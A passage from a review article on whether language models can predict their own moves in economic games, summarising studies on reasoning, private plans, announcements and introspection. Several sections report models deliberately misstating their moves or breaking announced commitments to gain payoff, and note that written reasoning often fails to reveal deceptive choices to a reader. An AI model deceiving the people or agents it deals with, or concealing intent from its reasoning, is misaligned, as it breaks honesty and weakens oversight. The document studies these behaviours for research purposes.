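| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 54.1% | 38.2% |

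Among the three models with published sizes, scores fall as size rises. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, leads on both tasks, and Nous Research's Hermes 4, with 405 billion, comes last on both. Each model comes from a different developer, so differences in training could easily explain the order. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini are a better comparison because they share a developer. GPT-4o, the larger model, leads by only 0.3 points on reasoned answers and by 5.2 points on words.

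The table also shows no sign that reasoning training helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both have reasoning modes, but one scores higher than GPT-4o, which has none, and the other scores lower.

Some of the differences may come from how the dilemmas were chosen. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were two of the three judges, so the filter favored dilemmas on which their answers were unusual. Both are near the bottom on reasoned answers, although they predict words well.

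The most relevant result comes from Naphade and colleagues, who ran a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at five reasoning settings from none to very high. On average, its forecasts were much closer to its reasoned answers than its quick answers were, so the model wasn't merely repeating its first inclination when asked to predict its conclusion. Because all the settings belong to one trained model, the result can't show whether reasoning training created this ability.

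The target here was also a stated probability, and a model that says it would take option A 70% of the time may not actually do so. This is a real concern given the earlier finding that chat models can describe a distribution far better than they can sample from it.

### How a quick forecast could anticipate reasoning

Naphade and colleagues examined the internal computations of Qwen3-32B to see why the forecasting question changed its answer. They looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the model's next step. In one late layer, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma when given the forecasting question than when given the quick question. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern from the quick question with the one from the forecasting question, they reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's answer.

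They conjecture that the wider spread leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would in written reasoning. If so, the forecast may improve because the model solves the dilemma better, which doesn't require any knowledge of itself. An equally capable outside predictor might improve in the same way. Something else causes the remaining three quarters of the change.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with arbitrary labels. Afterwards the model was better at naming the label when they asked what its first word would be, although the training had never included such a question. Ordinary training on behavior can therefore change what a model reports about that behavior, which gives some reason to think a model's self-description could stay accurate when training changes its play. But the labels were fixed responses to particular prompts,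 whereas a reasoning model works out its move each time, so the same mechanism may not apply.

### Moves that settle at the end of the reasoning

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured how much a model's reasoning changes its move. A 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against five opponents that each followed a fixed rule. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt said only that there was a 70% chance of another round. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and didn't name the opponent's strategy.

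The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after every sentence and made it state both what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They then tracked how its answers changed from before the first sentence to after the last. The table shows the average probability of cooperating, converted from their figures for the best move.

| Opponent | Best move | Cooperates before reasoning | Cooperates after reasoning |
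|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 73% | 17% |
| Always defects | Defect | 66% | 6% |
| Chooses at random | Defect | 68% | 13% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 71% | 35% |

The best move against tit-for-tat depends on the chance of another round. If that chance is 70% after every round, a game is expected to last 1/0.3, or about 3.3 rounds. Always cooperating then earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 10, while always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or about 7.3 in total.

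The fifth opponent, called grim, cooperates until the model defects once and then defects forever. The best move against it changes during the game, so it is not in the table. Reasoning raised the probability of the best move against grim from 41% to 88%.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't ask the model to forecast its own moves, but their figures show how a quick forecast could fail. The model's first inclination was to cooperate with all four opponents. A forecast based on that inclination would have been right in 17%, 6%, 13% and 35% of rounds, about 18% on average. Because the model usually ended up defecting, it could have been right about 82% of the time by always forecasting defection, but an outsider who had seen a few games could have done the same.

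The model also settled late on whether to cooperate or defect, reaching its final choice at a median of 98% of the way through its reasoning. Its answer about the opponent settled earlier, at 29% for the opponent that always defects and 40% for the one that always cooperates, but not until 88% for tit-for-tat. A forecaster therefore can't get the choice from how the reasoning starts, but a late choice can still be easy to forecast. Against the opponent that always defects, for example, the model defected 94% of the time.

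Longer reasoning sometimes made the model drop a correct belief. In about half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended up misidentifying its opponent's strategy, and in 94.6% of those it had identified it correctly at some point. In the tenth round of one game, for example, it had settled on tit-for-tat by about the 50th sentence of its reasoning. Around the 67th it returned to an earlier defection, and within eight sentences it had abandoned the belief and begun to favor defection.

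This happened more as games went on. The average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Once both players have defected for several rounds, tit-for-tat looks just like an opponent that always defects, and the prompt showed only ten rounds.

A model that reasons separately before forecasting and before playing can reach a different conclusion each time. If its forecasts vary as much as its moves, the averages in the table imply that forecast and move would match at least 88% of the time against the constant defector but only 54% against tit-for-tat. The true rates could be higher, because the model may choose the same move nearly every time after some histories, even if its moves are mixed on average. So reasoning-trained models that forecast well in one-shot games or against simple opponents may still do much worse when the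 history is ambiguous.

Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't reveal everything that might affect its move either. Tirapongprasert and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into the words it was closest to producing. Words about exploitation often appeared in these translations in rounds where the written reasoning never used them. In one case, they appeared 605 tokens before the model first wrote about being exploited.

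The two studies are consistent if a model can base a quick forecast on something better than a quick choice. The distilled R1 model's first inclination was a poor guide to its move, but GPT-5.2 could shift its forecast toward its eventual conclusion without writing anything out. Whether it could do this in a prisoner's dilemma is unclear, and no forecast made beforehand could be reliable in a round where one sentence about an old defection decides the move.

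### Beliefs that don't turn into moves

A model could also try to forecast its move by predicting its belief about the other player and working out the best reply. This works only if the model acts on its beliefs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether models do this in repeated games with random payoffs, where the opponent chose between two actions with fixed but hidden probabilities.

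They obtained a model's belief about those probabilities both by asking for it directly and by training a simple statistical tool to read it from the model's internal activity. They then calculated the best reply to that belief. Suppose a model believes that its opponent plays A 70% of the time. If its own action A earns 8 points against A and 2 against B, its expected score from A is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points. If its action B always earns 5, A is the better choice, and a model that plays B isn't acting on its belief.

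For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, the best reply to the belief found in the model's internal activity earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This comparison uses the model's whole distribution of moves, so a game in which the model made the right move 90% of the time would also count, because the other 10% lowers its average payoff. The average payoffs are more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's own play earned only 34.4% of the difference in payoff between random play and the best possible play, while best replies to its belief would have earned 96.2% of the rest.

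Part of the problem was that Llama preferred the letter A. When the best reply was labeled "A", Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it was much less likely to choose a best reply labeled "B", even when the researchers listed B first. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' moves a lot without reliably improving their payoffs, as with putting a model's own forecast into its prompt in the Trust Game.

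A forecast based on the best reply to a model's beliefs would therefore often be wrong. An accurate forecast would have to account for the preference for "A", which would be unlikely to appear in the model's explanation of its strategy.

Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between a model's stated beliefs and its moves depends on the model and the game. GPT-5.4 mini, run without reasoning, nearly always acted on its stated beliefs in games with two actions, where switching to the best reply raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%. A consistency test that used only two-action games could therefore make a model look more dependable than it is. The ultimatum game, with a hundred possible offers, might show the gap more clearly than the prisoner's dilemma, though the researchers did not test it.

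They also tried two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering. Both stated more accurate beliefs about the opponent in most games, and they mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Claude's written reasoning often included its belief about the opponent's strategy, which may have helped it act on that belief. If so, reasoning models should more often forecast their own moves correctly by working out the best reply, even if they have no more self-knowledge than other models. But the researchers reported the payoff comparison for GPT-5.4 mini and not for the reasoning models, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

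The researchers compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest had the most accurate beliefs about its opponents on average, and the order of the other two depended on the question. But a model can predict its opponents very well and still misjudge what it will do in response.

### What the model may answer

The measured gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the answers the experimenter offers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied this with values instead of moves. The researchers had 24 models choose between pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked 16 values by how often the models chose each one. They also ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas, and measured how well the two rankings matched.

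Experimenters usually force a choice between two options. Mahajan and colleagues also let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and left those answers out of the rankings. When they offered these options only in the abstract questions, the models' answers matched their choices in the dilemmas considerably better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences remained in the ranking. When they offered the options in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Several models then avoided so many choices that little was left to rank.

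Their comparison of consistency with general ability shows how much this can matter when studying the effect of scale. They had scores for 16 of the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between ability and consistency | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | −0.20 | 0.47 |
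| May abstain | Must choose | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| May abstain | May abstain | −0.04 | 0.88 |

Only one of the three procedures suggests that more capable models are more consistent. Its correlation has a p-value of 0.02, meaning there would be a 2% chance of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link. With three tests, each p-value should normally be below about 0.017, so this result just misses the threshold. A second measure of correlation gave a weaker result for the same data (0.42, with a p-value of 0.11).

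Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's value ranking into its prompt before the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away, most consistently in Claude models.

The same choice arises when an experimenter asks for a forecast in a game. Suppose a model always defects under five prompts and cooperates half the time under five others. If it has to forecast "cooperate" or "defect", it can be right every time under the first five and half the time under the rest, for a hit rate of 75%. If it can also answer "it depends" and does so for the five mixed prompts, all its remaining forecasts are right. A larger model might appear to predict itself better than a smaller one because it abstains more selectively, so researchers comparing models need to report how often each one abstained. Asking every model for a probability also avoids this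 problem.

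## Experiments that compare announcements and private plans with moves

In the experiments described so far, only the researcher saw a model's forecast. In many games, the model also announces a forecast to the other players. If it announces that it will cooperate and then defects, it may have predicted its move incorrectly, or it may have predicted correctly and misled the other players to influence them. A researcher who has only the announcement and the move can't tell which happened.

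It helps to ask the model for a private plan before it makes the announcement. In the diner's dilemma, where splitting the bill makes the expensive dish the selfish choice, the three answers might combine like this:

| Private plan | Announcement | Move | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Expensive | Expensive | The model foresaw its move and stated it truthfully |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | The model foresaw its move and misstated it |
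| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | The model did not foresee its move, or it changed its mind |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | The model planned to mislead, then did as it had announced |

The other diners see the same broken promise whether the model had planned to order the expensive dish or the cheap one.

### Private plans in six games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this design with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They used the six games from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, where Shi and colleagues had assigned the announcements, but let the models write their own.

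Each game had five players and ten rounds, and each round had three stages. Each model first planned in private, stating its intended move, its planned announcement, and how it would react to the others' announcements. The models then announced their moves in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each saw all the announcements and chose its actual move. After the round, each model saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in every other player, and those ratings went into its next planning prompt. The researchers ran each game 20 times, so a group of five copies of one model produced 1,000 moves per game.

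How often the models broke their announcements depended on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of them in the diner's dilemma but 15.3% in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude broke 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma, where each player does best if somebody else takes on a cost, and none in the weakest-link game. Llama broke about 10% in a game about fishing in a shared lake and 98.6% in the El Farol game, where a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the players go.

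In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had nearly always planned to break them. Private plans already included the deviation for more than 99% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama in the diner's dilemma and by Llama in the El Farol game. The share was above 90% for all three models in the public goods game. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's private plans included the deviation for only 4.5% of its broken announcements.

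In their conference abstract, Shi and colleagues seem to put the planned share of deviations above 96% for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol game as well. That figure looks wrong, because their detailed results class 15.9% of moves as planned deviations and 33.4% as unplanned ones, which makes the share about 32%.

### How well the plan forecasts the move

The share of planned deviations covers only rounds in which the model's move differed from its announcement, so it doesn't measure how often plans predict moves correctly overall. In a game with two options, a plan predicts the move correctly when plan, announcement and move all match, or when the model announces something else but follows its plan. For GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, these cases make up 52.4% and 1.3% of moves, so its plans were right 53.7% of the time.

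The table gives this hit rate for every game and model, followed by the hit rate of the announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 (plan / announcement) | Claude Opus 4.6 (plan / announcement) | Llama 4 Maverick (plan / announcement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 99.9% / 3.3% | 99.5% / 73.3% | 99.4% / 1.6% |
| El Farol bar | 61.5% / 50.7% | 68.4% / 63.4% | 100% / 1.4% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 53.7% / 70.8% | 64.4% / 38.1% | 90.5% / 34.3% |
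| Shared lake | 61.0% / 25.8% | 84.9% / 46.2% | 92.7% / 89.9% |
| Public goods | 94.3% / 74.5% | 95.6% / 80.2% | 94.8% / 12.4% |
| Weakest link | 91.6% / 84.7% | 100% / 100% | 91.7% / 75.0% |

In the last three games, players choose a number from 0 to 5, so a move can differ from both the plan and the announcement. The paper's text and formula treat such moves differently, so the plan figures for these games are upper limits.

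In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2's private plans almost always matched its moves, but its announcements almost never did, so the announcements are a poor measure of how well it predicts itself. Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, though its private plan still matched its move. It was probably not trying to trick the other players, because a selfish player gains nothing by hiding its own generosity.

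These near-perfect scores don't require much self-knowledge. GPT-5.2 earned exactly $2.00 in every round of the diner's dilemma, which is only possible if all five players always order the expensive dish. The average payoffs imply that, in 1,000 moves each, Claude ordered the cheap dish once and Llama ordered the expensive one about five times. Always forecasting a model's usual dish would be right 100% of the time for GPT-5.2, 99.9% for Claude and about 99.5% for Llama, at least as accurate as the models' own plans. In the El Farol game, Llama stayed home 999 times out of 1,000.

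Plans predicted moves least accurately in the El Farol game and the volunteer's dilemma, where the best move depends on what the others do. Models made their plans before hearing any announcements, so some of the misses may be sensible reactions to new information. For example, a model might plan to volunteer unless somebody else offers, then hear an offer and not volunteer. Shi and colleagues would count this as a miss even though the model followed its plan, because they compare only the intended move with the final one. GPT-5.2's announcements predicted its moves in the volunteer's dilemma better than its plans did, perhaps because most players had heard at least one other announcement before making their own.

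Accuracy also depended on who else was playing. In the diner's dilemma, Llama's plans were wrong 0.6% of the time when it played with other Llamas. When a single Llama played with four copies of GPT-5.2, its plans were wrong at least 15% of the time if it announced first and at least 28% if it announced last. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments and adjusts its own move, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

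An announcement can become accurate without any change in the move. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke its announcement every time in the first round but only 6% of the time in the second. It ordered the expensive dish almost every time in both rounds, but in the second it usually announced that it would. Scored as self-predictions, the announcements would have risen from 0% to 94% accuracy.

### The plan in the model's prompt

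Shi and colleagues repeated the model's private plan, its stated reasons, and its announcement in the prompt for the final move, so the forecast was not separate from the move. Some of the agreement between the two probably comes from models following a plan they could see, as the two Llama models seem to have done in Mannekote and colleagues' Trust Game.

Seeing its own plan before moving matters little for GPT-5.2 in the diner's dilemma, since a model that always orders the expensive dish would do so without a reminder. It could matter a lot in the public goods game, where Claude's average contribution rose from nothing in the first round to about two tokens in the last. Claude's plans matched up to 95.6% of its moves, but the experiment can't show how many would have matched if Claude had not seen the plans. Removing the plan from the final prompt would be a simple way to test this.

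Shi and colleagues also warn that a plan is generated text and may not reflect the process that produces the move. This is not a serious problem for measuring forecasts, because a forecast only has to match the move. It is a bigger problem for the claim that a model misled other players on purpose.

### Models that move first and then describe the move

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, more directly ruled out the possibility that a model misstates its move because it doesn't know what it will do. In their main setup, the model chose its move, then wrote the other player a message in its own words, and the other player moved last. The model's choice was already in the conversation when it wrote the message, so if the message named the other option, the model had misstated a move it had already made.

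The researchers tested eight models, with 144 runs of each condition at temperature 1. A person and GPT-4o mini separately judged which move the model claimed in each message, and a second person settled disagreements. Vague messages did not count as misstatements. The researchers prompted the models to earn as many points as possible, without mentioning deception.

The table shows how often each model misstated its move. The MATH score is the percentage of problems a model solves on a standard mathematics test.

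| Model | MATH score | Matching pennies | Matching pennies, other player has already moved | Prisoner's dilemma, options "A" and "B" | Prisoner's dilemma, options "cooperate" and "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.9% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 42% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.4% | 5% | 1% | 13% | 3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.9% | 16% | 0% | 27% | 63% |
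| Claude 3 Opus | 61.0% | 22% | 3% | 30% | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.5% | 28% | 9% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 28% | 3% | 69% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.4% | 49% | 17% | 72% | 94% |

The misstatements were too selective to be accidental. The five models that misstated their moves most often did so much less frequently when the other player had already moved and a false message could no longer help. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing A together but B is safe, models claimed A after choosing B in 164 runs and claimed B after choosing A in only 8.

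In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the eight models misstated their moves significantly more often when the options were named "cooperate" and "defect" instead of "A" and "B", although the payoffs were the same. Claude 3 Haiku's rate rose from 6% to 42%. A message promising to cooperate is probably more natural to write when an option has that name. A comparison of models' honesty in this game could therefore depend on the labels.

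### Reasoning ability and size

Taylor and Bergen conclude that models with better reasoning tend to misstate their moves more often, though they call the evidence weak in their discussion. They measured reasoning by the MATH scores that developers had reported for models given four worked examples. They left out Llama 3.1, which had no such score, leaving seven models.

Their main test compares how often a model misstates its move in matching pennies, where a false message could help, and in a setting where it would help less or not at all. It then correlates the difference with the score. The correlation is 0.806 (p = 0.028) when the comparison is the stag hunt. The correlations for the other two comparisons are not significant, and with three tests a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence.

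With so few models, the result depends heavily on Claude 3 Opus. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.62 and the p-value rises to about 0.19. If the plain misstatement rate in matching pennies is used instead, the correlation across all seven models is about 0.54 (p ≈ 0.21). Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet have nearly the same MATH score, yet Haiku misstated its move in 1% of runs and Sonnet in 28%.

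The study doesn't separate reasoning from size either. Five of the eight models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their sizes are unknown. Within the Claude 3 range, the smallest model misstated far less often than the two larger ones, which fits an effect of size. But the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models are the same size and had misstatement rates of 49% and 28% in matching pennies, so a difference in training must account for that gap.

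None of the eight models had reasoning training, so the closest evidence comes from a version of the experiment in which the model had to think step by step before it moved. In that version, the rate at which models misstated their moves rose from 49% to 61% for Llama 3, but fell from 22% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 28% to 19% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The other five models showed no significant change.

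*Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models from several families in scenarios where honesty had a downside. The models were significantly more likely to choose the honest option if they reasoned before answering, and longer reasoning generally made them more honest. They were choosing between honest and deceptive options, so the result may not carry over to messages in a game, but it is a good reason to doubt that reasoning produces misstatements as a rule.

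The same study also had Gemini 3 Flash read reasoning written by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and predict the final choice, which was withheld. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, no better than chance. Written reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for a plan that names the move.

### How often people keep their word

People also announce one move and then play another. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzes games between 42 students at a Chinese university and GPT-4o agents with assigned personalities. Each student played six rounds with each of five agents and could talk with the agent before every decision. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

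The students stated a decision in 821 of 1,260 rounds and kept 74.3% of these statements. They kept 74.0% of their statements that they would cooperate and 83.3% of the few that they would defect. Averaged over the six games, GPT-5.2 kept 52% of its announcements, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 67% and Llama 4 Maverick kept 36%. The comparison is rough because the games differ and the students could avoid committing to a move, while the models had to name one every round.

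The students' statements predicted their moves less well than the 74% figure suggests. In the last four of each student's games, 96% of the stated decisions were to cooperate, so the statements rarely distinguished students who would cooperate from those who would defect. When students announced a move they had not yet made in that game, they followed through only 40% of the time. Nobody asked them for a private plan, so some of the broken statements may have been changes of mind. Cooperation fell from 82.4% in the first round to 42.4% in the last.

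### Does better reasoning widen the gap?

A model that reasons better could be less consistent in public while predicting its moves just as well in private, because it might more often identify when a false announcement would increase its payoff. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2's announcements matched its moves 3% of the time, while its private plans matched them 99.9% of the time.

The three models together don't support the idea that reasoning causes the gap. The table gives the average hit rates over the six games.

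| Model | Private plan | Announcement | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 52% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 67% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 36% | 59 |

Llama is the only one of the three without a reasoning mode, and it has the largest gap. It also has the most accurate plans, partly because its moves were so uniform in some games. If reasoning widened the gap, the two reasoning models should have had larger gaps than Llama. But any particular ranking of three models would appear by chance one time in six, and these three come from different developers with different training.

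The idea therefore rests on a correlation across seven older models, which depends heavily on one of them, and on a plausible mechanism that no experiment has isolated. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 can run with more or less reasoning, so a researcher could vary only that setting and collect the private plan in a separate conversation. If more reasoning made the announcements less accurate but not the plans, that would be direct evidence for the idea.

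## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

GPT-5.2's private plans predicted its moves in the diner's dilemma almost perfectly, but anyone who knew that it always orders the expensive dish could have done the same. To test a model's self-knowledge, a researcher has to compare it with an outside predictor that has the same information. The model's self-advantage is how much more accurately it predicts its own behavior than the outsider does. The studies that measure self-advantage use tasks such as completing sentences, judging grammar and resisting a user who insists on a wrong answer, not economic games.

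### Training a model to predict itself

Much of the current debate goes back to Binder and colleagues, who found that, before fine-tuning, models predicted properties of their own answers about as well as a rule that always names the most common answer. They then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own answers. The training questions came from six sets of tasks and the test questions from six others, but both asked about the same properties, such as the second character of an answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

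Any model might learn such facts from enough examples, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same number of examples about the first.

| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. General ability can't explain why each model was better at predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

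GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, had a self-advantage of only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues suspect that it cannot work out its answer and then a property of that answer without writing anything down. This is their only hint that self-advantage grows with general ability, and it comes from one model of undisclosed size.

The trained models also learned something about how likely their answers were, although the training examples showed only the most likely answer to each prompt. When Llama predicted the second character of its next word in a list of animals, the average deviation between its predicted and actual distributions fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 afterwards, compared with 21.3 for the outsider.

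Reasoning training changes how models play, and another of their experiments tested whether a model's self-predictions follow a change in its behavior. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its answers to many prompts, including some unlike those in the new examples, which never asked about its own behavior. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. So a model's predictions can partly follow a change in its behavior without training on how to predict the new behavior. But this model had already seen thousands of training examples on predicting itself, which ordinary chat and reasoning models have not.

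The self-advantage disappeared on a task closer to a social decision, which was to predict whether a model would switch its answer after a user questioned it, for example with "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own switching with 74.5% accuracy, and a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior reached 76.5%. Training in self-prediction also brought no clear improvement on an existing test of whether a model can coordinate with itself, which it would need to do to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

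### Comparison with a near twin

A model can seem to have private knowledge of itself simply because the outsider is very different from it. Suppose a model predicts its own ultimatum offers correctly 85% of the time, and a model from another developer predicts those same offers correctly 60% of the time. If a near twin of the first model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, predicted them correctly 84% of the time, the twin's resemblance to the first model would explain most of the 25-point gap.

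*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) applied this control to 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one small detail that made one of them ungrammatical. They measured the model's knowledge directly, by checking which sentence it gave the higher probability, and then asked it in words which sentence was better English. They tested how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model. The closest pairs were versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values.

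A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near twin or another model in the same family. The match was significantly weaker only with unrelated models, where the correlation was 0.03 lower. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the test with 4,000 choices between two possible next words. Some of the choices were in nonsense sentences or random strings of words, so that the models could not all agree just by being right.

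This is some of the best evidence on size, because Alibaba, Meta and the other developers publish the parameter counts of these models. Models with at least 70 billion parameters answered questions about grammar more accurately than their own probabilities did, while for smaller models the probabilities were more accurate. Larger models' answers also matched their own probabilities more closely, but they matched those of other large models more closely too. Even among the large models, the researchers found no advantage for a model predicting itself.

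The two experiments may disagree because they tested different things. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while the 21 open models had no such training. The outsiders also differed. Even the closest pair in Binder's experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were far from identical.

The near-twin control may also miss one kind of self-knowledge. Suppose that model A answers a question about itself by internally working out what it would do, with some error. If the errors are unrelated to model B, then

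r(A's answers, B's behavior) = r(A's answers, A's behavior) × r(A's behavior, B's behavior).

If A's answers correlate with its own behavior at 0.25, and a near twin's behavior correlates with A's at 0.9, then A's answers correlate with the twin's behavior at about 0.23. The match weakens steadily as the other model, B, becomes less like A, with no jump when B is A itself, so the lack of a jump can't rule out that models simulate themselves. Self-simulation should still make A's answers match its own behavior much better than an unrelated model's. The observed gap of 0.03 is small, but the correlations were so low that there was little room for a larger one.

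### Does simulating yourself count?

Binder and colleagues define a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger outside model, which has the first model's training data and gets the same question, does not. The model can get its answer by any method, including working out its move internally and then reporting a property of it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, disagrees. He accepts that models are better at predicting themselves than at predicting others, and explains this by a model's access to its own learned concepts. But he argues that these results don't show any awareness of its own processing, and he would call this ability self-modeling, self-knowledge or self-simulation. He reserves "introspection" for reports about a model's internal states, and sets four requirements for it:

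- The report is accurate.
- The internal state causes the report, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written, which anyone could read.
- The model registers the state before it puts the state into words.

A model's forecast of its own move in a prisoner's dilemma could be accurate and still fail the last requirement. If the rules of the game make "defect" the most likely next word, the model will say "defect" whether the researcher asks it to play or to predict. Its prediction then repeats its move without representing any fact about itself.

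Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested the requirements by changing the internal activity of Claude models. He recorded the pattern that represented a concept, such as text in capital letters, inserted it while the model processed an unrelated prompt, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They were the most capable models he tested and generally did best across his experiments, but their lead may not come from size. Some older models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests, and Lindsey cautions that the models differ in many other ways. A model that notices an inserted concept also can't necessarily predict that it will offer 30 points in a game.

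Whether self-simulation deserves the name introspection is partly a dispute about words. A researcher who wants accurate forecasts of game play doesn't need to settle it, because either kind of knowledge would give the model an advantage over outsiders. But the distinction does matter for what a model can predict. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model can internally compute its answer to a single prompt while reading it, so training can teach the model to report that answer. A rate, such as how often the model cooperates across many situations, depends on all its parameters and is not present in any one computation. Answering "Would you defect in this exact game?" and "How often do you defect against strangers?" may therefore require different abilities.

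Self-simulation is of limited use because it works best when the researcher can give the model the exact prompt. As Binder and colleagues point out, a researcher who has that prompt can simply run the model on it. Forecasts would be most valuable for situations that nobody can reproduce in advance, where the model has only a description.

### Asking about the model and asking about AI in general

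Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behavior, from either descriptions or the exact test questions, and compared them with several kinds of outside predictor. Their nine evaluations, none of them an economic game, covered demographic bias, accuracy on knowledge questions, giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, picking a wrong answer that earns more points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, two behaviors of an airline's customer service agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They scored each predictor by how well its forecasts tracked changes in how often a model did these things from one situation to another.

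In the basic self-report, a model read a description and answered a question such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" The researchers then gave it more information. In one version it saw its own measured rates in other situations, and in another it saw the exact test questions and forecast its behavior on each. Outsiders got the same information, as the table shows.

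| Predictor | Information | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description | +0.04 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | Description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | Exact questions | +0.24 |
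| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact questions | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | Exact questions | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | What they did in the same situations | +0.53 |

More information improved models' predictions of their own behavior, but it improved outsiders' predictions at least as much. A model given the exact questions predicted its behavior no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general (difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). The best forecasts of a model's behavior came from observing what other models did in the same situation, without asking the model itself.

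The generic question may be a flawed control, because a model asked about "AI agents in general" might silently work out what it would do itself and report that. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this in a side experiment on knowledge questions. When they asked models to predict the scores of another named model, the predictions fitted the predicting model's own scores (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). If this effect were large, equal scores for the two questions would show only that the model simulated itself in answering both.

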